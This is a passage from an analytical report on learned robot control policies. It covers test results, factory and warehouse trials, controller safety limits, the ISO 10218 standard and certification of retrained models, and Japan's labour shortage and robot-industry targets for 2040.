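Chen and colleagues also tested policies in Nvidia's Isaac Sim simulator and found that they depended heavily on familiar surroundings. When the researchers changed the lighting, background, clutter and objects, π0.5's score fell from 20.9 to 5.8 out of 100, counting partly finished tasks. The simulated rankings were a poor guide to the physical ones. Among the ten policies tested both ways, InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth in simulation but second on real robots. The two tests used different tasks, so this comparison does not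 directly measure simulation-to-real transfer, but it is a good reason not to choose a policy by its simulated score alone.

A third test, in *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), was very close to the bin-picking job. A Franka arm moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The work comes from Positronic Robotics, which made none of the four policies it tested. Each policy was first trained on the same 13 hours of demonstrations, and the operator did not know which policy was running.

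GR00T N1.6 moved an item within 30 seconds only 51% of the time, and π0.5 did so 47% of the time. If each item the robot permanently lost is counted as four minutes, both policies averaged between 77 and 78 seconds per item. A person controlling the same arm remotely took 10.5 seconds. The operator made a safety stop in 4.2% of the runs with each policy. Small changes to the setup also affected performance. GR00T's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points when the camera and the bin were on opposite sides instead of the same side.

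Many published success rates are based on much less evidence. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), researchers usually make fewer than 15 attempts per evaluation. None of these three tests used an arm from Fanuc, Yaskawa or Kawasaki. More precise arms might help with tasks such as inserting a charger, but they would not stop a policy from choosing the wrong object.

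### Two trials in factories

Siemens, the German engineering company, tried to use π0.5 for packing at its factory in Erlangen (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026, *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*). Two robot arms had to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile, put it into a box beside the product and press it down so that the box would close flat.

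The team recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about 10 hours' worth. It also fixed the box and bin in place and added lights, so test conditions were nearly the same as in training. The final success rates still "did not meet expectations". The paper does not report these rates, but its percentages for each type of failure are consistent with 13 failures in each of the last two tests. Each test began with 30 bags, so the success rate was probably no higher than about 57%.

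In 65% of the failures, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23% the robot picked up more than one bag. A person doing this job would shake the bag to settle its contents, but the team left that step out, partly because the model had no way to track how many times the robot had already shaken the bag.

The South Korean robot maker Neuromeka had much better results at its own motor factory. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that placed motors in a holder, inserted three flexible cables into each one and soldered them. The holes were only 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres wider than the cable tips. A conventional program set the order of the steps and replayed fixed movements wherever it could. Learned models helped the robot pick up the motors and guided the cables and the soldering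 iron. Each model needed less than 20 minutes of recordings.

In 5 hours and 10 minutes, the robot produced 108 motors and completed 322 of 324 cable operations correctly, or 99.4%. Both failures occurred because the software registered a cable as fully inserted before it was. Since each motor has three cables, the two failures could have affected two motors, or 1.9% of them. The robot averaged 159 seconds per motor, not counting safety pauses, while experienced workers averaged 141 seconds.

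Everyone who reported this result works for Neuromeka, and a single five-hour run cannot show what happens after weeks of wear or with a new batch of parts. The two factory jobs were also too different to prove that one design is better. Still, Neuromeka's approach looks more promising for a factory. Its engineers left fewer decisions to learned models, and a sensor under the motor could detect when a cable was stuck, so the robot could pull the cable back and try again.

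### Robots at customers' sites

Robots have made more progress in warehouses. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed five industrial tasks for the research institute Epoch AI and found only one, picking and placing varied items, in regular production. They estimated its reliability from interviews with roboticists at above 99%, and possibly 99.9%. A warehouse operator can design the site around the robot, and Amazon's Vulcan robot calls for a person when it cannot handle an item. The review found that robots typically work 3 to 10 times slower than people, although they can make up some of the difference by working longer hours.

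Most of the evidence on commercial use comes from the companies themselves. Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account by Ultra, an American company whose robots pack online orders. One robot, running the newer π0.6 model, worked a full shift at a customer's site with "96.4% autonomy", and remote staff helped when it ran into trouble. If that figure is a share of working time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra did not say how many times staff stepped in, which would matter to a factory manager because one 17-minute interruption is very different from 100 ten-second ones.

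The longest-running factory example is at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Two humanoid robots from the American company Figure AI loaded sheet metal into a welding machine there, and a conventional robot did the welding, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and more than 90,000 parts loaded over 11 months. At ten hours a shift, those hours equal about 125 shifts for one robot, or about 62 per robot if the total covers both.

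Figure AI aimed for more than 99% accurate placement per shift and no human interventions, according to heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the number of interventions remains undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell how close the robots came. All About Industries reports that BMW has since begun using Figure's next model for logistics at the same plant. This suggests the first trial went well enough to justify another, but it is weak evidence about the error rate.

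### How a controller limits a learned model

Kageyama reported that Huang acknowledged in Tokyo that robots that move independently could be dangerous, and said this was why Japan's reputation for quality made it a good place to develop them. Engineers usually address this danger by having the learned model generate movements and a conventional controller enforce limits on speed, force and distance.

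If a policy supplies 15 positions a second and, after misreading an image, puts the next one 30 centimetres away, the gripper would have to move at about 4.5 metres a second to reach it in time. A controller with a limit of 1 metre a second would either let the gripper move less than 7 centimetres in that time or stop it. The controller can also keep the arm out of forbidden areas and stop it when the joints meet unexpected resistance.

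Distance limits have to allow for the time it takes to stop. In a simplified example, a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre a second. The sensors and controller need 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm needs another 0.4 seconds to brake steadily. During that half-second, the two move towards each other by:

(1.6 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.1) + (½ × 1 × 0.4) = 1.1 metres

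The controller therefore has to react when they are at least 1.1 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement errors. If the arm moves at only 0.25 metres a second and can brake in 0.1 seconds, the required distance falls to about 0.36 metres. This is why many robots slow down when someone comes near and stop only when the person comes closer.

Neuromeka's robot had a slowdown zone and a stop zone of this kind and worked without a fence. However, the system that detected people was itself a neural network processing laser measurements of the area. If it had missed someone, neither zone would have taken effect. A conventional safety scanner checks whether anything has entered a fixed zone, so it is less flexible but much easier to verify.

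### What the limits miss

A controller with these limits protects people and equipment from many bad movements, but it cannot detect whether the robot is doing the right job. The Siemens robot could have moved slowly and gently and still left a cable on top of the product. A hospital robot could carry the wrong patient's medicine at a safe speed. The limits also have to account for what the robot is holding, since a soldering iron can burn someone even when the arm barely moves.

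Factories can catch many of these mistakes by checking the result separately. At Neuromeka, workers hung a 2.5-kilogram weight from the soldered cables for a minute and measured the electrical resistance between them. A packing line could weigh or photograph each box before closing it. Such checks are easiest when a product has a clear standard to meet, and harder for an open-ended task such as tidying a room.

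Another method is to have the robot stop and ask for help when its model is uncertain. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that the results depend heavily on where developers set the threshold. As with Hitachi's train doors, most of the warnings can be false. If a robot failed 29 times a day, a monitor that caught 90% of the failures but also flagged 2% of the successful cycles would call staff about 83 times, including 57 false alarms. A less sensitive monitor would interrupt staff less often but miss more failures.

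### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. In 2025 it received its first major revision since 2011, according to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers such as Fanuc. Part 2 is for the integrators who build complete robot cells, and it emphasises safeguards and risk assessment, according to The Robot Report.

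The new version is much more explicit about safety functions, which are controls, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, that must work reliably because people's safety depends on them. It requires more than 20, up from only a few in the 2011 version, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, which adds that every robot manufacturer has gaps to close. The standard also divides robots into two classes with different requirements and specifies how to measure the maximum force of Class I robots, according to a list of changes from ANSI, the American standards institute.

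Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* lists further changes. The revision adds cybersecurity requirements, guidance on grippers and on loading parts by hand, and rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate document. The list includes no rules specifically for learned models.

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1 of the standard, treats a robot as an incomplete machine. A bare arm may meet the standard, but its safety in use also depends on the gripper, the parts, the layout and the program, so Fanuc or Yaskawa cannot establish in advance that it will be safe for every customer. Part 1 also excludes medical and healthcare robots, and service robots in places open to the public. The hospital robots that Fujitsu and Kawasaki want to build will therefore have to meet other standards, even if they use an arm that already complies with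 this one in a factory.

### Why retraining is a problem for certification

A certifier assesses a machine in a particular state. If engineers change one line of a conventional program, they can usually work out which movements it affects and test those again. Retraining a learned model can change billions of parameters. A model retrained to handle oily castings may become worse at handling clean ones, or may reach into the bin from a different side, and nobody can detect these changes by reading the parameters.

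The standards for safety functions are also far stricter than any test of a robot policy so far. Certifiers such as Intertek use ISO 10218 alongside ISO 13849, which grades safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. A common grade for robots, level d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers can calculate this rate for a conventional safety circuit from the reliability of its parts and how it detects faults, but they have no accepted way to calculate it for a large robot policy. Proving that a policy meets level d by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years with one robot running continuously.

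The practical solution is to keep the policy out of the safety functions. If the controller's limits keep the cell safe whatever movement the policy commands, engineers can retrain the policy without having the limits approved again. The integrator still has to check that the original risk assessment applies, which it may not if, for example, the robot now throws parts that it used to place. This approach makes the robot slower, because the limits have to be set for the worst case.

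This settles only the safety question. The factory also needs to know whether the new version does the job as well as the old one, and an earlier score is a poor guide. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, π0.5 ranked last of five policies on the Franka arm without task-specific training and first after it. Arkhangelskiy estimates that a standard test needs 600 to 1,500 pairs of attempts to detect a difference of five percentage points. Factories care about much smaller differences:

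| Drop in success rate | Cycles needed with each version | Time per version at 30 seconds a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 98% | About 2,300 | 19 hours |
| 99.9% to 99.8% | About 23,500 | 8 days |

These figures give an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A busy factory could run the first test in a day or two. The second would be hard to repeat for every monthly update, especially if the robot did several jobs. But frequent updates are part of the appeal of learned models. Ultra, for example, trains the next version of its model on cases in which people had to help its robots. A cautious factory could keep using one version for months, try each new one on a single robot, and keep the old one ready in case the results got worse.

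### Risks of connecting robots

Fujitsu named cyberattacks, system-wide failures and data leaks as risks of connecting robots, but did not explain in July how its platform would prevent them.

An attacker who took over a shared platform could send valid commands to every robot connected to it, regardless of manufacturer. The limits in each robot's controller would still hold unless the attacker could change those too, but they would not stop a robot from making weak welds or delivering medicines to the wrong ward.

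The Robot Report notes that ISO 10218 now covers cybersecurity, but only where it affects the robot's safety. WSPS's *New ISO 10218:2025*, a training session from a Canadian workplace-safety organisation, includes threat assessments, which examine who might attack a system and how. A stolen recording or a badly made product may well fall outside these rules if it does not endanger anyone near the robot. Customers would have to cover such cases in their contracts with Fujitsu and the robot makers.

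System-wide failures can happen without an attacker. Suppose a factory has 40 robots, and each robot's computer is down 0.1% of the time, or about 9 hours a year. Usually only one robot will fail at a time, and the other 39 can keep working. If all 40 depend on a single platform that is down just as often, the total loss of robot time is the same, but the whole factory stops at once. A faulty model update could be worse, because every robot might keep running and make the same mistake. Fujitsu could limit the damage by sending updates to a few robots first and by letting each robot finish its current job safely without the platform.

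Data can leak at several points. A platform that combines orders, stock levels and robot recordings would hold much of what a competitor might want to know. A person who helps a stuck robot remotely usually has to see through its cameras, which may show patients if the robot is in a hospital. Nguyen and colleagues blurred the faces in their test recordings, which helps protect people's privacy but would not hide an unreleased product or how a factory makes it.

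## Can these robots ease Japan's labour shortage and strengthen its robot industry?

Robots can do some of the work that Japanese employers struggle to staff, but the worst shortages are in construction, care and driving rather than in the factories that buy most of Fanuc's and Yaskawa's robot arms. Japanese companies are still strong in industrial robots, but the government's sales target for 2040 depends on a newer kind of robot in which they have fallen behind.

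### Where Japan is short of workers

Japan had 73.29 million people aged 15 to 64 on 1 March 2026, 265,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to the Statistics Bureau. OECD data in FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026) suggest a similar average annual fall since 2021. The decline will probably speed up. In 2023 Japan's National Institute of Population and Social Security Research projected a working-age population of 62.1 million in 2040, which implies an average loss of about 765,000 people a year, nearly three times the current rate. Meanwhile, the number of people aged 75 or over, who need the most care, grew by 479,000 in the year to March 2026.

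Even so, employment reached 69 million in October 2026, the most since comparable records began in 1953, and unemployment was 2.4%, according to 日本時事新聞's news report on the official labour survey, *就業者6900万人、1953年以降で最多* (2026). Older people account for part of this employment. In *人手不足の全体像* ("The full picture of the labour shortage"), 春夏冬 (2026) counts 9.43 million workers aged 65 or over and argues that the shortage is mainly a mismatch between the jobs people want and the jobs on offer.

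The October figures from public job centres, in 日本時事新聞's *有効求人倍率、2026年10月は1.19倍で前月と同水準* (2026), support that argument:

| Occupation | Openings per job seeker |
|---|---|
| Structural construction work | 8.55 |
| Civil engineering labour | 6.96 |
| Care work | 3.96 |
| Driving | 2.56 |
| All occupations | 1.09 |
| General office work | 0.30 |

These ratios show where employers have trouble hiring, but not how many workers they lack. In August, structural construction had 8.25 openings per job seeker, yet a transport ministry survey of eight main building trades found a shortage of only 1.3%. Builders probably find many of their workers outside the public job centres.

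The shortage in manufacturing seems milder. In Kumamoto, a prefecture with a large chip industry, the regional labour bureau recorded 1.24 openings per job seeker for production workers in July, against 3.07 for care workers. But manufacturers' new openings nationwide were 7.7% higher in October than a year earlier. A survey by the credit research company Teikoku Databank found that 69.2% of transport-machinery makers were short of regular staff, compared with 53.6% of all companies, according to 日本時事新聞's *正社員不足の企業53.6％、10月で5年連続5割超* (2026).

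METI also expects Japan to have 4.4 million too many clerical workers in 2040 and 540,000 too few on-site workers, such as builders and carers. The labour ministry estimated in 2024 that care alone would need 570,000 more workers in 2040 than in 2022. The two estimates are not directly comparable, partly because METI assumes companies will widely adopt AI and robots. The government warned in 2023 that trucking capacity could fall 34% short of freight demand by 2030 without countermeasures.

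METI also expects a shortage of 3.4 million people who can use AI and robots. A factory that cannot find a welder may therefore struggle to find someone to set up a welding robot.

### Jobs that existing robots could do

Japanese factories installed 19% fewer industrial robots in 2025 than in 2024, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. The IFR expects only slight growth and no major recovery soon. Installations fell even though companies were short of staff, so a labour shortage does not guarantee robot sales.

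Cost is one reason. METI said in a January 2026 briefing that conventional robots suit large, repetitive jobs, while a small job often needs a custom system that takes a long time to develop. Suppose a robot cell costs ¥10 million and saves ¥4 million a year in wages (invented numbers). It would pay for itself in two and a half years. If the product changed twice a year and reprogramming cost ¥1.5 million each time, the saving would shrink to ¥1 million a year and payback would take ten years. If a learned model cut the cost of each change to ¥300,000, payback would take about three years.

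AI could therefore help even where an ordinary robot can already make the movements. But the savings depend on how much work the whole installation takes. A model that learned to handle a new part in an hour would make little difference if an engineer still had to spend two weeks redesigning the gripper and checking the safety fence.

METI's review of the government's 2015 and 2019 robot plans similarly found that they encouraged cooperation and trials, but that robots spread less than the government had hoped. System integrators did not become much better at automating difficult jobs, and robot makers never had enough similar orders to keep a production line running.

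A rough division between the two kinds of work looks like this:

| Sector | Often possible with existing machines | Needs more adaptable robots |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Welding, painting, loading identical parts | Small-batch assembly, fitting cables |
| Logistics | Moving pallets, stacking uniform boxes | Unloading jumbled cargo, packing mixed orders |
| Construction | Inspecting sites, guided digging | Tying reinforcing bars in varied layouts, finishing rooms |
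| Care | Night monitoring, carrying meals and linen | Dressing, bathing and lifting people |

The government has set similar priorities. The Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略* (2026) ("AI robotics strategy") starts with inspection, transport, cleaning, palletising, handling, welding, painting and machining. It leaves "finger work" (指作業), which takes dexterity and judgement, until about 2030 or later. Many of the tasks that care homes and building sites lack staff for are finger work.

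Robot arms could shorten a lorry driver's wait at the warehouse, though they cannot replace the driver. If a driver works 12 hours and spends three of them waiting and loading, halving those three hours would leave 10.5 hours for driving instead of nine, an increase of 17%.

Huang also said in *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* that welders and machinists are retiring without passing on their skills, and that AI could teach those skills to the next generation. This could work for skills that sensors can record. A camera can film a welder's hands, but the welder also listens to the arc, watches the molten metal and decides when to start again. Developers would have to record those signals and the quality of each weld before the welder retired.

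### What studies of earlier robots found

Research on earlier robots in Japan gives little reason to fear mass job losses or to expect robots to reduce vacancies.

*Robots and Employment* (2024), by the economists Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito, examines robot shipments to Japanese industries from 1978 to 2017. It uses changes in robot prices to estimate how robots affect employment, because a growing industry buys machines and hires people at the same time, which makes a simple comparison of industries with many and few robots misleading. When welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, carmakers had more reason to buy robots than electronics makers did, whether or not the car business was doing well.

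"Robots and Employment: Evidence from Japan, 1978–2017" estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by 2.2%. The likely explanation is that robots cut costs, which let companies sell more and hire more people for the tasks robots didn't do. In the United States, however, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points.

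The Japanese result is less encouraging than it sounds for a country short of workers, because a factory that buys robots and then expands may have more vacancies than before, even if it produces much more per person.

Care homes showed a similar pattern. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), by Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka, draws on a 2017 survey of Japanese nursing homes. Better-run homes may be more likely to buy robots, so the study used differences in prefectures' robot subsidies to help isolate the robots' effect. Homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less difficulty keeping staff. Regular nurses earned less per month, perhaps because they worked fewer night shifts.

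*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), a later study by the same researchers, followed nursing homes over time. The link with employment was strongest for monitoring robots, which alert staff when a resident moves or gets out of bed. Homes that adopted robots also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer pressure sores, though this study does not prove that the robots caused the improvement.

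春夏冬 reports that a fifth of care workers hired through employment agencies leave within six months, and the agencies charge an average of ¥597,000 per hire. A robot that made night shifts easier could therefore help a care home keep its staff, even if it replaced no one.

Robots can also make more work. The anthropologist James Wright watched a Japanese care home test a lifting machine, a robotic seal and a small humanoid, and described the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Staff soon stopped using the lifting machine because wheeling it from room to room took time they would rather have spent with residents. The humanoid could lead exercises, but a carer had to stand beside it and encourage people to join in. One home cannot represent the whole country, but a survey of robot purchases could easily miss the kind of extra work Wright describes.

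Even modest time savings could matter. In August, public job centres had about 150,000 more openings for care workers than people looking for such jobs. Japan has roughly 2.1 million care workers, so saving each of them 7% of their time, or about 34 minutes in an eight-hour shift, would free about as much labour as 150,000 workers provide. That saving would have to be net of the time staff spend moving, cleaning and supervising the robot.

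These findings may not apply to robots run by learned models. In the first study, factory robots did fixed tasks and people did the rest, but an adaptable robot could take over some of the remaining tasks. It could then replace more workers, or make automation worthwhile for small companies that would otherwise close for lack of staff. The care studies covered mostly sensors and simple aids, so they provide little evidence about robots that can dress someone.

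Kageyama reported that executives at the July event also hoped robots could look after elderly people living alone. This is much harder than helping in a care home, where staff can step in when a robot gets stuck. In *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), the IFR expected wide use of AI in conventional industrial robots within five to ten years. But it ruled out mass adoption of general-purpose humanoids in homes or factories in the near or medium term.

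### Who buys and makes industrial robots

China installed nearly ten times as many industrial robots as Japan in 2025, according to the IFR:

| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Fewer than 25,000 | −8% |
| World | More than 600,000 | +11% |

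Installation figures count robots in the country that uses them, and Japan exports most of the robots it makes. According to the IFR, Japan made 45% of the world's robots in 2020. That share has probably fallen since. In 2025, Chinese makers installed 195,000 robots in China alone, about 32% of robots installed worldwide.

The IFR's public figures do not break sales down by company, so the Japanese makers' shares are rough estimates. Fanuc's 1.1 million installed robots are at most 22% of the 5 million now operating, since some of Fanuc's no longer work. The IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion. Yaskawa's robot revenue of ¥247 billion is about 9% of that at 160 yen to the dollar, though it probably includes services that the IFR leaves out. Kawasaki is smaller than either company in industrial robots. The Chinese maker Estun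 has reported shipping more industrial robots in China in the first half of 2025 than any foreign brand.

Foreign makers, however, regained some ground in China in 2025. Their installations there grew by 27%, while those of Chinese makers grew by 15%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The Chinese makers' share of their home market fell from 57% to 55%. Installations in car factories rose by 38%, which may have helped foreign companies that specialise in large welding robots. One good year does not reverse foreign makers' long-term loss of market share, but it shows that many Chinese factories still choose foreign robots when cheaper local ones are available.

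### What the 30% goal means

The government wants Japanese companies to win more than 30% of a ¥60 trillion robot market in 2040. That share would be worth more than ¥18 trillion, and the strategy rounds the goal up to about ¥20 trillion.

The ¥60 trillion is a forecast by the consulting company McKinsey, and it covers only what METI calls multipurpose robots, such as humanoids, four-legged robots and arms on mobile bases. News reports often call it the whole robotics market. There is no useful present share on the same definition, since companies have barely begun to sell such robots. METI's nearest figures are for other markets in 2022:

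| Market | Size | Japanese companies' share |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, 2022 | ¥0.8 trillion | 65.9% |
| Service robots, including drones, 2022 | ¥2.8 trillion | 11.7% |
| Multipurpose robots, 2040 | ¥60 trillion (forecast) | More than 30% (goal) |

Japan's share of the first two markets combined was about 24%:

((0.8 × 65.9%) + (2.8 × 11.7%)) ÷ 3.6 ≈ 24%

A rise from 24% to 30% would mean an increase from about ¥0.86 trillion to ¥20 trillion, or 23 times as much. Multipurpose robots also have more in common with service robots, where Japan is weak, than with welding arms. In 2022 American companies had 35.5% of the service-robot market and Chinese companies had 33.3%.

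Even the 65.9% share for industrial robots is uncertain. The IFR values the market at $16.7 billion, or about ¥2.7 trillion, which is more than three times METI's figure. The weaker yen and later growth explain some of the gap, but the two figures probably also cover different things. Japan's share could be considerably lower under the IFR's definition.

The forecast may be far too high. If multipurpose robots cost ¥3 million on average and made up the whole market, reaching ¥60 trillion would require sales of 20 million robots a year, over 30 times the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. The number would be lower if the market included software and servicing, and higher if robots were cheaper.

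The domestic target of 10 million AI robots working in Japan by 2040 is just as ambitious. Companies and public bodies would have to add about 700,000 a year, even if none wore out, which is more than the number of robots installed in factories worldwide in 2025. The target covers 18 fields and will include machines much simpler than a factory arm, but *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026), a report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, noted that the use and performance of AI robots in real settings remain limited.

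### Precision and factory data against scale

The AI robotics strategy lists Japan's strengths as industrial robots, a deep supply chain for parts, experience of running robots, safe design and high-quality data from workplaces. The government hopes for a cycle in which working robots produce data, the data improve the models, and better models increase robot sales. Huang made a related argument in Tokyo, pointing to Japan's reputation for precision and to *kaizen*, the practice of continuous improvement.

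A robot arm that positions parts to within a fraction of a millimetre and runs for years without a breakdown is valuable in factories whatever software controls it. Growing foreign sales in China suggest that customers will pay for these qualities. Japanese companies can also profit by supplying motors, gears and sensors for other countries' robots, and the Cabinet Secretariat's policy package offers support for mass-producing these parts.

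But the main problem with robots that learn their tasks is their software, which better hardware does not fix. The *RoboDojo* tests showed that an arm good enough for a job can still fail at it because of its software.

Data could help with that, but Japan's factories do not necessarily have the right kind. To teach a robot to fit a cable, developers need recordings that capture the cable, the gripper and the movements together. Years of motor temperature readings can help predict a breakdown, but they are not enough for this kind of training. AIRoA is collecting robot data for a shared Japanese model and plans to release a test version as open source around June 2027. Under METI's plan, companies that use the shared data and models would be asked to contribute data in return, which might overcome some of their reluctance to share.

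China has an advantage because the cycle Japan's government hopes for has already started there. Chinese factories had about 2 million robots in operation, according to the IFR's May release, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan's. The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029. Even at 5%, China would install 76,000 more robots a year by then, twice the size of Japan's 2025 market. Developers with more customers have more chances to find faults and can spread their costs over more sales.

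Most of those 2 million robots repeat fixed movements and produce little data that is useful for training AI models, so the number of robots overstates China's lead in data. Nvidia's training set for Cosmos 3 is better evidence of that lead, because most of its robot data came from China's AgiBot.

Chinese companies also compete hard on price. Unitree sells its R1 humanoid for $5,900, or about ¥900,000, according to METI. A low price lets laboratories and start-ups buy many robots and test what they can usefully do. Japanese start-ups have much less money for such experiments than American ones. METI noted that the warehouse robotics company Mujin raised ¥36.4 billion in December 2025, while Figure AI had raised more than ¥150 billion in September.

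Japan's position therefore looks strongest in factory robots, where customers already pay for precision and service, and weakest in cheap general-purpose machines. The ¥20 trillion goal depends mainly on the second group. A Japanese company could still do well in hospitals or care homes if it started early and built robots around how their staff work, since data from a Chinese car factory would be of little use there. But it would need many customers, and METI concedes in its briefing that Japan does not yet have much demand for multipurpose robots.
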